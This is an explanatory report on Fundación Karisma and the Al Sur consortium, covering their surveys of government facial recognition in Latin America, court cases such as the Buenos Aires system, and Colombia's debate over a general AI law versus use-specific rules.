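# Fundación Karisma, the Al Sur consortium and AI regulation in Latin America

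## What are Fundación Karisma and Al Sur, and how do they work together?

Fundación Karisma is a Colombian civil society organisation that studies how digital technology affects people's rights and argues for changes in law and policy. It belongs to Al Sur, a consortium of Latin American groups that do similar work in their own countries. Both pay close attention to how governments use technology, such as cameras that match faces against a police database or software that ranks poor households for benefits. Both also take part in the region's debate over artificial intelligence (AI) laws.

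### Karisma

Héctor Botero, an industrial engineer and entrepreneur, founded Karisma, according to the foundation's notice about its 2023–2027 board. The founding year is less clear. *Informe de gestión 2024*, Karisma's management report by Castañeda, Moreno Arocha and Rodríguez, refers to two decades of work, which puts the start in the early or mid-2000s. Carolina Botero led the organisation for more than ten years. Catalina Moreno Arocha and Juan Diego Castañeda took over as co-directors on 1 February 2024.

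Karisma's two co-directors want it to inform, and take sides in, the hardest debates about how technology affects human rights and social justice. For 2025, they committed to keep checking whether technology projects promote both. The concern for social justice explains much of Karisma's choice of subjects. The co-directors' examples of technology now entering daily life include the scores that govern access to social assistance, identity checks for bank transactions and the supervision of people at work. All of these can affect people's privacy as well as who gets help.

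Karisma usually starts by listening to a particular group of people. Its staff combine social and legal analysis with the knowledge of in-house technologists, then take proposals to Congress, the executive or the courts. In November 2022, for example, attackers encrypted the systems of Sanitas, a Colombian health insurer with almost five million members. Karisma studied how the attack affected women who care for sick or dependent relatives, because they were the ones trying to get appointments and medicines authorised while the platform was down.

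In 2024 Karisma carried out 22 studies and published seven. It also tracks bills that mention technology, with 54 in the 2023–2024 session of Congress and 75 in the following session by the time of the management report. Eight of the bills it was following dealt with AI.

Karisma took in about 727,000 US dollars in 2024 and spent about 881,000, covering the gap from institutional funds. Two thirds of its income came from grants for particular projects. Core funding, which an organisation can spend freely, fell from 20.4% of income in 2023 to 9.8% in 2024, and Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that this left Karisma more exposed when international funding shrank in 2025. Contributors included Privacy International, Internews, the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund and two fellow members of Al Sur, Derechos Digitales and TEDIC. Google Colombia and Meta also contributed, in categories that together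 made up 6% of income.

### Al Sur and its members

Al Sur is a consortium of eleven civil society and academic organisations. In a submission on the Global Digital Compact, the United Nations agreement on digital cooperation, Al Sur (2023) said its main purpose was to build a space where Latin American civil society can understand digital technologies better and act together to influence decisions about them. According to *AlSur consortium* (2020), by the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC), an Argentine member, the organisations pool experience and technical skills, assess policies and international decisions that may affect the region, and bring a regional position to forums where each would otherwise act alone.

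The consortium probably dates from about 2017. In April 2023 its members wrote that they had worked together for six years and produced more than 20 joint publications. ADC noted in August 2020 that Al Sur had only recently launched a website, so the groups seem to have worked together for about three years without one.

The April 2023 submission names all eleven members. The table lists them alongside the tasks that Venturini and Garay credit to them in *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, the consortium's 2021 report on facial recognition.

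| Member (April 2023) | Country | Credited part in the 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC) | Argentina | Data |
| Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión (CELE), Universidad de Palermo | Argentina | None |
| Coding Rights | Brazil | Method, data |
| Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor (Idec) | Brazil | Data |
| InternetLab | Brazil | Method, data |
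| Derechos Digitales | Region-wide, from Santiago, Chile | Method, data, writing, review |
| Fundación Karisma | Colombia | Method, data, review |
| Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales (R3D) | Mexico | Method, data |
| Instituto Panameño de Derecho y Nuevas Tecnologías (IPANDETEC) | Panama | Method, data |
| TEDIC | Paraguay | Method, data |
| Hiperderecho | Peru | Data |

Nothing suggests that the membership has changed since then, though there is less evidence for the period towards 2026. Al Sur had eleven members in 2020, and its *GDC Stakeholders Consultations* (2024), a contribution from March 2024, gives the same number. Wahnish (2026), in Derechos Digitales' *Anual Report 2025*, confirms that Al Sur is active and that Derechos Digitales belongs to it, but does not name the other members. Wahnish also describes an Al Sur report on surveillance in seven countries, including El Salvador,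 where no 2023 member was based. This is weak evidence of a new member, because the 2021 report already covered nine countries, one more than the members' eight home countries.

### How the members divide the work

The credits of the 2021 report show how Al Sur's members divided the work. Seven members, including Karisma, proposed the method. Thirteen people from ten organisations then gathered the data in April and May 2021. Three of them, Castañeda, Juliana Valdés and Joan López, were from Karisma and covered Colombia. Jamila Venturini and Vladimir Garay of Derechos Digitales wrote the text. Castañeda, María Paz Canales of Derechos Digitales and Cristin León reviewed it. The credits list León's affiliation as Al Sur itself, which suggests that the consortium had at least one person working for it directly.

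Researchers in each country used a standard form for every facial recognition system they found. They recorded its purpose, whether it was running, who supplied it and under what kind of contract, and what legal basis the authorities relied on. They also noted whether anyone had consulted the public, studied the effects on privacy or human rights beforehand, or planned an outside audit. To fill in the forms, they filed access-to-information requests, interviewed officials and companies, searched the press and government websites, and asked local activists and journalists. This work depends on knowing a country's institutions, and a national member such as Karisma can offer that knowledge. Because the researchers all used the same form, two writers at one organisation could compare 38 systems across nine countries.

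This arrangement affects how much of an Al Sur text one can attribute to Karisma. Most likely, Derechos Digitales drafted any given sentence in the 2021 report and a Karisma reviewer accepted it. By contrast, the members drafted the Global Digital Compact submission after a series of collective meetings, and it carries no individual credits. Al Sur also mentions a hearing before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights at which only some of its organisations spoke. Members also work in pairs, as Karisma and TEDIC did when they compared the digital threats facing human rights defenders in Colombia and Paraguay. A document in Al Sur's name is therefore good evidence of what the members were willing to publish together, but much weaker evidence of Karisma's full views on the subject.

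Derechos Digitales also handles grant money for Al Sur. *Al Sur Coalition*, a public grant record from the American Mott Foundation, lists 200,000 dollars for July 2023 to June 2025 to document threats and abuses, report jointly to authorities, and carry out training and advocacy. The foundation describes Derechos Digitales as "both a core participant and the fiscal sponsor" of the coalition. A fiscal sponsor receives and accounts for money on behalf of a group, often one without its own legal entity. The grant averages 100,000 dollars a year for eleven organisations, about a seventh of Karisma's own income in 2024. This suggests that Al Sur has a modest budget and that its members raise most of their money separately, although other donors may well have contributed to the coalition.

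A second grant of the same size runs from January 2026 to December 2027. According to the Mott Foundation's *General Purposes*, this one provides general support to Derechos Digitales, and the foundation wants to build on the organisation's "leadership within the Al Sur Coalition". Derechos Digitales therefore drafts documents and holds funds, and at least one donor sees it as a leader in the consortium. This does not give it formal authority over the other ten members, and neither grant record describes how the consortium makes decisions.

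### The terms of the debate

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, such as whether they qualify for a benefit. It doesn't have to use AI in the strict sense. Colombia's Sisbén, which classifies households by need, is an example whatever technique it uses, because agencies rely on the classification to decide who may receive social programmes.

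The distinction matters once legislators start to define AI. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026), a policy report from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, describes Chile's survey of the algorithms used across its public sector. Some agencies reported simple automated mechanisms as AI. The survey also found that algorithms were allocating some social benefits without people knowing it or having a way to complain. A law that covers only sophisticated AI could miss systems like these.

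A framework law is one general law covering AI across many uses and sectors. Use-specific rules each cover one use, such as police facial recognition or the allocation of benefits. Chile has been pursuing a framework law with a bill modelled largely on the European Union's AI Act, but the government of President José Antonio Kast does not want to continue with the bill in its current form. Colombia passed Law 2502 of 2025, a narrow reform that increases the penalty for impersonation when the offender uses AI, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in July 2026. Gutiérrez and Hurtado conclude from such cases that targeted reforms advance more easily than comprehensive ones. That seems right, but the Colombian reform and a similar one in Peru punish individuals who misuse AI. Neither is aimed at the government systems that Karisma and Al Sur study, and use-specific rules for those systems may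 be much harder to pass.

The EU AI Act takes a risk-based approach, which sorts uses of AI by level of risk and sets heavier duties for riskier ones. Peru adopted a simplified version in a regulation that took effect in January 2026. It prohibits uses in the top tier, allows high-risk uses with restrictions, and leaves the rest to general principles and rules. Public bodies must analyse the impact of their high-risk systems, but the analysis is voluntary for private companies. The main alternative in this debate is to start from people's rights and assess how a system affects them. Castañeda and colleagues put the import of foreign regulatory models, including risk-based ones, at the top of Karisma's concerns about Colombian AI bills. One law can use both approaches, and Gutiérrez and Hurtado stress that legislators often combine several.

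A human rights impact assessment can be used with either. It is a study of how a system may affect people's rights, done before anyone buys or uses the system. It is broader than a privacy assessment, which covers only the risks of using personal data.

Soft law means principles, ethical frameworks and recommendations that are not legally binding, such as Chile's 2021 national AI policy. Statutes can also have little legal force. Peru's Law 31814 of July 2023 was the first statute in Latin America devoted specifically to promoting AI, but Gianfranco Mejía, a Peruvian academic who spoke at the webinar on which Gutiérrez and Hurtado based their report, called it a short declaration of principles with no concrete obligations.

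### How much regulation there is

Gutiérrez and Hurtado also maintain a database of AI regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean. On 3 July 2026 it held 716 instruments from 23 countries and territories. Brazil had 212, Mexico 126, Colombia 101, Argentina 95 and Peru 73. These five countries account for about 85% of the total.

The database contains far more bills than binding rules. Only 113 instruments, fewer than one in six, had been approved, while 423 were still pending and 165 had been shelved. Gutiérrez and Hurtado class 109 as general AI rules and 268 as rules on one specific AI topic. Another 166 are laws on other matters with a substantial section on AI, such as data protection statutes, and 91 authorise the use of AI in a sector such as health or justice. The remaining 82 mention AI only in passing. The database lists 101 instruments for Colombia, whereas Karisma singled out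 eight AI bills, partly because the database goes back to 2007 and includes shelved bills, local rules and passing mentions of AI.

Most of the activity is recent. No year before 2023 produced more than 38 new instruments, but there were 156 in 2023, 216 in 2024 and 206 in 2025. Gutiérrez described a regulatory "tsunami" that has not let up. The database shows only 26 for the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that description unless new bills take some time to be added.

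Even at the slower pace, the backlog of bills is large. Gutiérrez doubts that legislatures have the capacity to discuss so many proposals seriously at once, and the small organisations that try to read and answer them must have the same difficulty. Al Sur is at least well placed to do this, because eight of the eleven members on its 2023 list work in the five countries where most of the bills are.

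## What has their joint research found about automated systems used by governments?

Most of Al Sur's joint research on government systems is about facial recognition. The consortium surveyed the technology in 2021 and published an update in 2025. Both times it found governments adopting facial recognition with few specific rules and little public information. Three Argentine researchers, Xavier Ibarreche, Camila Di Lorenzo and Carolina Martínez Elebi, carried out the update for the consortium, so Karisma's part in it is less clear than its part in the first survey.

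### The 2021 survey

A facial recognition system needs a way to capture images, software to analyse them and a database of faces for comparison. Venturini and Garay explain that a fault in any of these can produce a failed match or a false positive, where the system mistakes one person for another.

The researchers looked only at systems that governments had set up, mainly to watch public spaces or to check people's identity before they could use a public service. They left out systems in shops, shopping centres and private banks. Of the 38 systems they found in nine countries, 22 were active, three were pilots and five were out of use, and authorities were still installing the other eight. Only seven dated from before 2018.

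Most of the systems were for policing. Thirty had public security as a purpose, and 31 monitored public spaces, where a camera's mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest. Ten controlled access to economic, social or cultural rights, such as state benefits. In Brazil, for example, pensioners must prove every year that they are alive, and the government wanted an app to replace the in-person visit. The pensioner sends a selfie, which the system compares with a stored photograph. A mistake could stop someone's pension.

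The table gives Venturini and Garay's count for each country and some of the suppliers they traced.

| Country | Systems in 2021 | Some of the suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 10 | Mostly unknown |
| Brazil | 6 | Serpro (state-owned), Facewatch (UK) |
| Colombia | 5 | EMTEL and Bytte (Colombia), IDEMIA (France), Herta Security (Spain) |
| Argentina | 4 | Danaide (Argentina), NEC (Japan), IDEMIA (France), DATYS (Cuba) |
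| Costa Rica | 3 | IDEMIA (France) |
| Mexico | 3 | Dahua (China), Teléfonos de México (Mexico) |
| Panama | 3 | Huawei (China), General Dynamics Mission Systems (Canada) |
| Paraguay | 3 | Asunción Comunicaciones (Paraguay) |
| Peru | 1 | Desarrollos Terrestres (Peru) |

Local companies often installed or resold foreign companies' software. Some of the foreign suppliers were controversial. The Mexican state of Coahuila gave Dahua a contract worth about 29 million US dollars without a tender, although the United States had sanctioned the company in 2019 over human rights abuses against a Muslim minority in China. In Panama, the Chinese government paid for Huawei's 9.3 million dollar system. In Chile, the researchers could identify suppliers for only one of the ten systems, mainly because public bodies were slow to answer their requests.

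Authorities cited a legal basis for 14 of the 38 systems. Most of the rules they relied on dealt with other matters, such as ordinary video surveillance or fare evasion, and the authorities stretched them to cover face matching. A few mentioned biometric data, including a Brazilian order on driving licences. Local experts thought none of the rules adequately addressed human rights.

Other safeguards were rarer. Venturini and Garay count two systems with some public participation beforehand. Elected regional councillors discussed one in Chile, and organisations could send letters to the Buenos Aires legislature about the city's system for finding fugitives. Venturini and Garay count one impact study in the body of the report but two in its conclusion. The one they describe is also in Buenos Aires, where officials told ADC they had run tests to reduce the error rate and put controls on staff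 access. These measures sound more like quality control than a human rights impact assessment.

The report also counts three systems as audited, using a generous definition. The audits it counted were an announcement by Bogotá's mayor about possible future audits of the city's data agency, a committee of Buenos Aires legislators, and a university's supervision of new equipment on Bogotá's buses and stations. If anything, then, the headline figures overstate how many safeguards there were.

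### The TransMilenio cameras

In 2015 Bogotá signed an agreement with EMTEL, a partly public utility company, for a video surveillance system that would recognise the faces of passengers on TransMilenio, the city's rapid bus network. The agreement was worth about 3.1 million US dollars. EMTEL subcontracted another Colombian company to supply cameras, lighting and screens. However, the system needed a database of photographs for comparison, and none existed.

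Bogotá's oversight office, the Personería, investigated two deputy managers of the city's surveillance and security fund. They faced charges of negligence for ignoring warnings about the missing database. The investigation closed in 2021, and the city abandoned the system the same year. Venturini and Garay cite Karisma's work on the case.

The facial recognition never went into operation, so this is evidence of careless purchasing rather than of harm to passengers. It's also a good argument for assessing a system before signing a contract. Asking which faces the system would search for, and where the photographs would come from, would probably have revealed the problem. The university supervised the installation and operation of the equipment, after the city had already committed the money.

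Courts stopped two of the other four systems, both in the São Paulo metro. In one case, Idec, the Brazilian consumer group in Al Sur, sued over cameras meant to read passengers' emotions, and the court awarded 100,000 reais in collective damages. Chilean authorities withdrew an identity app after failures and security problems, and a Chilean project to combat fare evasion never started.

### The 2025 update

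In *Reconocimiento facial*, published in the Argentine newspaper Clarín, Brodersen (2025) interviewed the researchers who wrote the update. They worked from late 2024 to early 2025, using news reports, official documents and company data. They rechecked the 38 systems from 2021 and added 45 new ones, for a total of 83 in 15 countries. They also interviewed trade specialists to understand how surveillance products circulate.

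Chile had the most active systems on the new list, followed by Brazil, which was also the region's main destination for Chinese surveillance technology. Argentina's foreign suppliers came from Cuba, Japan, France and Canada, and one local company had been especially successful at winning new municipal customers. Di Lorenzo said that the United States, China and the European Union were regulating trade in these technologies, while Latin American governments showed little interest and focused on farm and mining products.

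The total more than doubled between the two surveys, but the increase doesn't measure how fast governments' use of these systems grew. The second survey covered six more countries, and its total of 83 includes systems from the first list that were already out of use. Some of the 45 added systems may also have existed in 2021 without the researchers finding them.

Al Sur's surveys missed many facial recognition projects in Brazil. In April 2025, researchers from the federal public defender's office and CESeC, a Brazilian research centre on security, counted 376 active projects there, more than four times Al Sur's total for the whole region. The two groups may define a project differently, but this probably can't explain such a large gap. Al Sur's list is therefore a sample, and Chile may rank above Brazil simply because of which cases Al Sur's researchers found. Ibarreche said that the update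 does not name a "most watched" country. The two groups largely agree on regulation. According to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), the Brazilian researchers found no law governing facial recognition cameras and no adequate outside oversight.

The figures for Argentina are easier to compare because both count active systems in one country, with four in 2021 and six in the update. The federal biometric system and those in Tigre and Salta stayed in use, the Buenos Aires system dropped out of the count, and new projects went ahead in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. The total is six only if all three new projects count as active. This looks like real expansion, but the numbers are small and a more thorough search could also have raised them.

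Secrecy makes all these counts less reliable. In Argentina, the authors could confirm some contract details only through investigative journalism. The country's security ministry answered only part of a May 2025 request about facial recognition and cited national security for the omissions, according to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026). Paraguay had already used the same justification by 2021, when TEDIC, Al Sur's Paraguayan member, was challenging it in court. Gullo and Alimonti (2026) report in *EFF, TEDIC and CEJIL Challenge Secrecy in the Use of Face Recognition* that TEDIC and two other organisations have since filed a complaint with the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

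### Should governments prohibit facial recognition in public spaces?

An automatic identification system has to scan everybody in a crowd to find one wanted person. Martínez Elebi told Brodersen that this indiscriminate identification fails the tests of necessity and proportionality in inter-American human rights standards, so there is no balance to strike between privacy and security. It can also discourage people from protesting, and it treats them as suspects before there is any evidence. Martínez Elebi added that the systems make systematic errors and that police have less intrusive options, such as targeted investigations, measures under a court order and ordinary cameras without automatic identification.

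The proposal would cover most of the systems in the 2021 survey, but not identity checks such as the Brazilian pension app. It goes further than the 2021 report, which described bans and moratoriums elsewhere but concluded by calling for transparency, public debate and a human rights approach. It also goes further than Al Sur's request to the United Nations for moratoriums, which are temporary.

Officials reply that facial recognition catches dangerous people. Emmanuel Ferrario, then deputy head of the Buenos Aires city government, wrote that it had led to the arrest of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists, according to El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*. Villegas's *Cornejo confía en que podrá “acorralar a los delincuentes” con las cámaras* reports that Alfredo Cornejo, the governor of Mendoza, expects it to help "corner" criminals. Officials also say it makes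 travellers feel safer. That may be true, but it would not show that travellers are safer, and Al Sur's surveys did not measure either.

The Buenos Aires system is a good test of both arguments because courts have examined it. When the city launched it in 2019, officials promised to use it only to find fugitives. According to *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026), the system used identity numbers from a national list of wanted people to fetch biometric data from the civil registry. It then loaded the data into the city's cameras, which raised an alert when they found a match. Nobody monitored this process, and the list contained errors that a person could easily have spotted.

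Guillermo Ibarrola spent six days in detention in 2019 because of the system. He was suspected of a crime in Bahía Blanca, a city he had never visited. According to Derechos Digitales, he tried to explain that there must be a mistake, but the authorities corrected it only while they were moving him to a provincial prison. Brodersen reports that the wanted man had the same name. The error was therefore probably in the list, and the cameras may have matched Ibarrola's face correctly to the wrong record. If so, more accurate software would not have helped him, though someone checking the file might have.

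Two Argentine organisations, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA) and the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales, challenged the system in court. They pointed out that 141 of the 1,648 people detained had no warrant against them, according to Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023). About one detention in twelve was therefore a mistake, and the other 1,500 or so people detained were wanted.

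The system did catch fugitives, but Ferrario's claim is hard to believe. He counts 2,000 murderers and rapists, while the court case's total is 1,500 people wanted for any offence. He could be right only if his figure covers a much longer period or counts detentions differently. Neither figure shows how many of the 1,500 fugitives the police would have found by ordinary means, which is the most important evidence for deciding whether the system was necessary.

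Facial recognition has also failed in Brazil, where CESeC identified 24 cases between 2019 and April 2025, according to O Jacaré. Venturini and Garay cite a finding that 90% of 151 people detained through the technology in Brazil were of African descent. That figure doesn't separate errors by the software from bias in the warrants or in where police put the cameras.

The Buenos Aires courts have mostly objected to how the city ran its facial recognition system. In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended it after police detained a woman who should not have been on the list, according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento*. That July the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's appeal against his order, La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported. The critics won the main case in September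 2022, when Judge Elena Liberatori ruled in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022) that the city had introduced the system without properly protecting residents' rights, and declared it unconstitutional. An appeal court agreed in April 2023.

Al Sur members also took part in this litigation. ADC brought a separate constitutional challenge, and Derechos Digitales submitted a brief, *Amicus curiae en relación con el expediente 182908/2020-0*, in ODIA's case.

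By October 2026 the courts had lifted the suspension, on condition that auditors can examine the system. Abel describes three possible kinds of audit. The simplest compares the data going in with the results coming out, without looking at the software. Another examines the data and the effects on privacy, and the most thorough tests every module separately. The kind of audit has not yet been decided. A thorough one may be difficult, because the original supplier said it only held a licence for another company's software and could not provide information about it. The 2021 survey found the same arrangement elsewhere in the region.

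The city now wants a new supplier, reportedly the American company Clearview AI, and would have judges request the profiles to search for. Yori writes in *Este es el decreto que reglamenta el reconocimiento facial en las cámaras* that Mendoza's new decree also limits facial recognition to arrest warrants, searches for missing people and checks on house arrest under a court order. Rules like these might have prevented Ibarrola's detention, if the judge had noticed the error. They don't resolve Martínez Elebi's main objection, because the cameras would still scan everyone. Amnesty International also wants a ban on biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and found that Clearview had not published a human rights impact assessment.

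The Buenos Aires record strongly supports strict controls but is less decisive on prohibition, which depends mostly on whether scanning everyone is acceptable even with very few errors. The best practical argument for prohibition is that governments can change what they use a system for. When Gallardo suspended the Buenos Aires system, Javier Milei, then a member of Congress, publicised the ruling. In late 2024, with Milei as president, the national government proposed using biometric technology to identify protesters and take away their social benefits.

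### Other automated systems

Al Sur has also run an observatory of the technologies that Latin American governments used against COVID-19. Al Sur's two facial recognition surveys do not cover software that ranks or scores people without using their faces, such as Sisbén, which Karisma wants Colombia to regulate. Derechos Digitales has done more on this subject in its own name, studying automated systems in justice in Colombia, job allocation in Brazil, social services in Chile and health in Uruguay.

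## What does Karisma want from an AI law in Colombia?

Karisma wants Colombia to regulate particular uses of AI before it attempts a general law. It held this view by November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when Carolina Botero was still its director. Botero (2022), in *Inteligencia Artificial, retos de la regulación*, argued that rules make sense when a concrete situation calls for them. She said legislators should start with a subject such as digital violence, copyright or state surveillance, ask how technology in general has changed it, and only then ask what AI adds.

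Botero's view of facial recognition depended on its use. Botero thought it helpful for confirming a customer's identity in online shopping, but supported a moratorium on it in public spaces until there was more information and a set of rules. Botero also wanted public bodies to follow the precautionary principle and avoid doing harm, rather than adopt the start-up habit of acting without permission and asking forgiveness later.

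At that point Karisma still thought ethical frameworks could help guide developers. A year later it told Congress that the law had to go further than soft law and settle questions that would otherwise end up in court.

### Karisma's objections to the 2023 bill

In an intervention dated 1 December 2023, Fundación Karisma (2023) responded to bill 200 of 2023, a general AI bill before the House of Representatives. The bill's sponsors had proposed it as a statutory law (*ley estatutaria*), the type Colombia uses for fundamental rights, which needs a special procedure and prior review by the Constitutional Court. Karisma welcomed the bill's algorithmic audits and human rights impact assessments but called it unworkable and possibly counterproductive, mainly because the sponsors had not consulted the affected groups before writing it.

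Karisma's first complaint was that the definition of AI was wide enough to include a pocket calculator. It thought a better definition would not solve the problem, because experts do not agree on one. In its view, "AI" is a marketing and press term that lumps together very different things, including video recommendations, delivery routes, crime prediction, chatbots and Sisbén. Each has its own risks, so a single law could be impossible to enforce and give people a false sense of protection.

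Supporters of risk-based regulation can reasonably respond to the calculator example that a wide definition does little harm if the heavy duties apply only to dangerous uses, since a calculator would fall in the lowest tier. But that depends on careful drafting. Juan David Gutiérrez, who co-wrote the regional study of AI regulation, found that the government's later bill required impact assessments for every AI system, including harmless ones.

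A narrow definition can exclude too much. Bogotá's oversight body, the Veeduría Distrital, has suggested separating AI from traditional statistical tools. That would exclude the calculator, but perhaps also Sisbén.

Karisma also objected that the bill borrowed heavily from richer countries. Colombia mostly buys AI systems developed abroad, such as the facial recognition software its police use. These systems may make more mistakes with women and racialised people. Colombia also supplies poorly paid workers who label training data and moderate social media. Karisma wanted the law to deal with both issues. It considered growing poverty, punitive policing and inequality more urgent dangers for Colombia than AI escaping human control.

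This is a fair criticism of a copied law, but a general law can cover foreign systems. Participants in a working group on the 2025 bill agreed that it should apply wherever people in Colombia use a system's output, even if the developer is elsewhere. Enforcing such a rule against a foreign company would be harder. Karisma did not explain how its own approach would solve that problem, although a government can at least set conditions on the software it buys. Karisma's list of urgent rules also left out the working conditions of data labellers.

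Karisma also wanted separate rules for the state and for companies, because they have different responsibilities and can harm people in different ways. Bill 200 covered both. Karisma thought the bill's purpose was unclear because it tried to promote AI and restrict it at the same time.

The last objections concerned existing law. Karisma said that researchers who use text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, generally need permission from copyright holders. Without an exception for research, a law meant to encourage AI would leave much of this work illegal. But at a hearing in September 2024, Sonia Amaya of Promúsica, which represents record companies, asked Congress not to include any copyright exceptions.

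Colombia's data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, makes the Procuraduría, the office that oversees public officials, responsible for supervising how public bodies handle personal data. According to Fundación Karisma, the Procuraduría had never used this power, so agencies were expanding their use of AI while nobody supervised the personal data the systems depended on. This is probably Karisma's most important point, because new rules for state systems will achieve little if nobody enforces them.

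### A forum first, then rules for urgent uses

Karisma advised against a single law at that stage. It proposed a forum where researchers, companies, civil society, public agencies and other affected groups would recommend what to regulate and how. Congress could then consider a new text with broad support. Karisma accepted that this would be slower and more complicated.

It also named four subjects that needed rules urgently:

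- automated or partly automated decisions by public bodies, such as those based on Sisbén
- automated surveillance, including facial recognition and crime prediction
- copyright restrictions on research that uses text and data mining or machine learning
- automated decisions that directly affect working conditions

These categories are fairly broad, so Karisma was not asking for a separate law for every piece of software. A rule on automated decisions by public bodies could cover benefits, school places and tax inspections without defining AI. This makes Karisma's position easier to defend than the phrase "use-specific rules" might suggest.

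The two parts of the proposal are in some tension, because a forum that includes every affected group takes time and the four subjects are supposed to be urgent. Karisma did not say whether Congress should wait for the forum before acting on those subjects.

### How each kind of law would treat Sisbén

Sisbén is a useful test because the government's 2025 bill (043 in the Senate, 324 in the Chamber) would probably have covered it too. The bill sorted AI systems into risk tiers, which Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* compares to a traffic light. Systems used to allocate state subsidies were in the middle tier, which allowed them under strict supervision.

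The table compares the bill with a possible rule for Sisbén. Karisma did not draft such a rule in 2023, so the right-hand column only illustrates its approach.

| Issue | Bill 043/324 | Possible rule for Sisbén |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Applies if Sisbén meets the legal definition of AI | Names Sisbén, whatever technique it uses |
| Main duties | An impact assessment and other duties shared by high-risk systems | Limits on the data used, an explanation of each classification and a deadline for correcting errors |
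| Agencies that use the result | Depends on their role under the general rules | Must check disputed classifications before refusing a benefit |
| Supervision | A new authority led by the Ministry of Science | A named body with power over the planning department, which runs Sisbén |
| A new scoring system | Covered if it is AI and falls within a risk tier | Needs another rule or an amendment |

The specific rule is clearly better for a family that loses a benefit because its record is wrong. Under that rule, the family would know where to complain and what the agency must do. An impact assessment might show that such errors are common, but the agency might still not correct that family's record.

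A general law can also be too blunt. In 2024 Alirio Uribe, a sponsor of the successor to bill 200, included scoring people's profiles for credit and for social policy among the practices the bill was meant to prevent. Read literally, that could mean prohibiting Sisbén altogether, whereas the government's bill would have let it continue under supervision. Under either kind of law, Congress would have to decide what it wanted to happen to Sisbén.

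The specific rule loses its advantage when the government introduces another system. If the rule names only Sisbén, an agency could score applicants with different software and have no new obligations to them. A rule covering Karisma's broader category of automated public decisions would mostly close this gap, but it would need more general language, like that of a framework law.

### The case for a framework law

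The government presented its bill as a complete legal framework for developing and using AI. The Ministry of Science (Minciencias) explainer *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025) says the bill would combine risk management and protection of rights with support for innovation and scientific capacity. This would give agencies and companies a common set of duties, and people would not have to wait for Congress to address each new use of AI.

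Uribe made a similar argument for the 2024 successor bill, according to Gaceta del Congreso's *Audiencia Pública número 05 de 2024* (2024). He said the Colombian state was already making decisions with algorithms, without any control, and that health, education, justice and the military were all using AI. He wanted a general law first and expected more specific rules for each field to follow, whereas Karisma would start with the specific rules and leave the general law until afterwards.

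Other speakers at the hearing gave reasons to doubt both approaches. Víctor Ayalde, an academic and lawyer speaking in a personal capacity, said Europe had spent years studying digital markets and writing detailed rules for particular cases, but new developments overtook them. Use-specific rules could age in the same way. Lina María Duque, head of the communications regulator, warned that laws aimed directly at a technology also become obsolete quickly. Duque suggested putting only the essentials in a statute and leaving the rest to regulations or an expert authority, so that the rules could be updated faster.

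The strongest reason for a framework law is that it could create an authority to collect complaints about many systems, build technical expertise and notice when several agencies make the same mistake. Karisma's finding that nobody supervises the state's use of data supports creating one. However, Congress could also fix that gap by reforming data protection law, as Karisma recommended, without first agreeing on a definition of AI.

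The government's choice of authority, the Ministry of Science, was also unpopular. The Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), a working group run by two Bogotá universities, found more agreement on this than on anything else in the bill. Its participants wanted an independent, specialised body. The ministry also promotes AI, and would have had to supervise other parts of the same government. Even if a framework law creates an authority, that authority may not be willing to challenge the planning department over Sisbén.

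Some critics of general AI laws want much less regulation than Karisma does. Lorenzo Villegas Carrasquilla, a technology lawyer, told the 2024 hearing that Congress should focus on applications of particular concern, which sounds like Karisma's position. But he also said that no AI risks requiring a special law had yet materialised in Colombia, and that the existing ethical framework and general laws dealt with most concerns. Karisma thinks several uses urgently need binding rules, but its argument against a general law could easily help people who want Congress to do nothing.

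Karisma's case is convincing for state systems that already affect people's benefits or freedom. Congress knows enough about Sisbén and police cameras to write rules for them now. The case is weaker for uses that nobody has anticipated, where a few general duties and a competent authority would be valuable. A law on automated decisions by public bodies, with an independent supervisor, would combine the strengths of both approaches and still be much narrower than the government's bill.

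### Participation in the 2024 AI policy

Karisma complained about consultation again in August 2024. The government published a draft national AI policy on 6 August and allowed comments until 15 August. Karisma, eight other organisations and Gutiérrez wrote to the planning department and two other government bodies the same day, asking for an extension to 28 August. The public had just over a week to read the draft and agree on a response, after officials had worked on the policy for more than seven months.

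Karisma had taken part in a government consultation that May, but according to the letter, the session dealt only with how to carry out proposals and left no room for Karisma's wider concerns. Viviana Vanegas of the planning department gave a more favourable account at the September hearing, saying the department had been inviting companies, academics and civil society since the start of the year to help define the problem and the policy's main themes.

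Both accounts may be accurate. The department did consult people, but an early workshop does not replace time to read the draft. The letter raised concerns about personal data, government use of AI, and regional and gender gaps, but took no detailed position on the policy's content.

The number of bills makes participation harder still. Karisma was already tracking dozens of technology bills in each session of Congress, and in March 2026 the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor counted 28 pending bills on AI. Esther Montoya, who represented the European Union at the 2024 hearing, said that so many parallel bills scattered attention and resources, and recommended combining them. A small organisation can follow one large bill more easily than a dozen small ones, which is a practical advantage of a framework law that Karisma did not address in its 2023 intervention.

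### What happened to bill 043?

The government tried to combine them. Minciencias' first version, *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), dates from May and was probably bill 442, which lapsed about a month later. The ministry then introduced bill 043, which merged more than thirteen initiatives, and President Gustavo Petro asked Congress in September to treat it as urgent.

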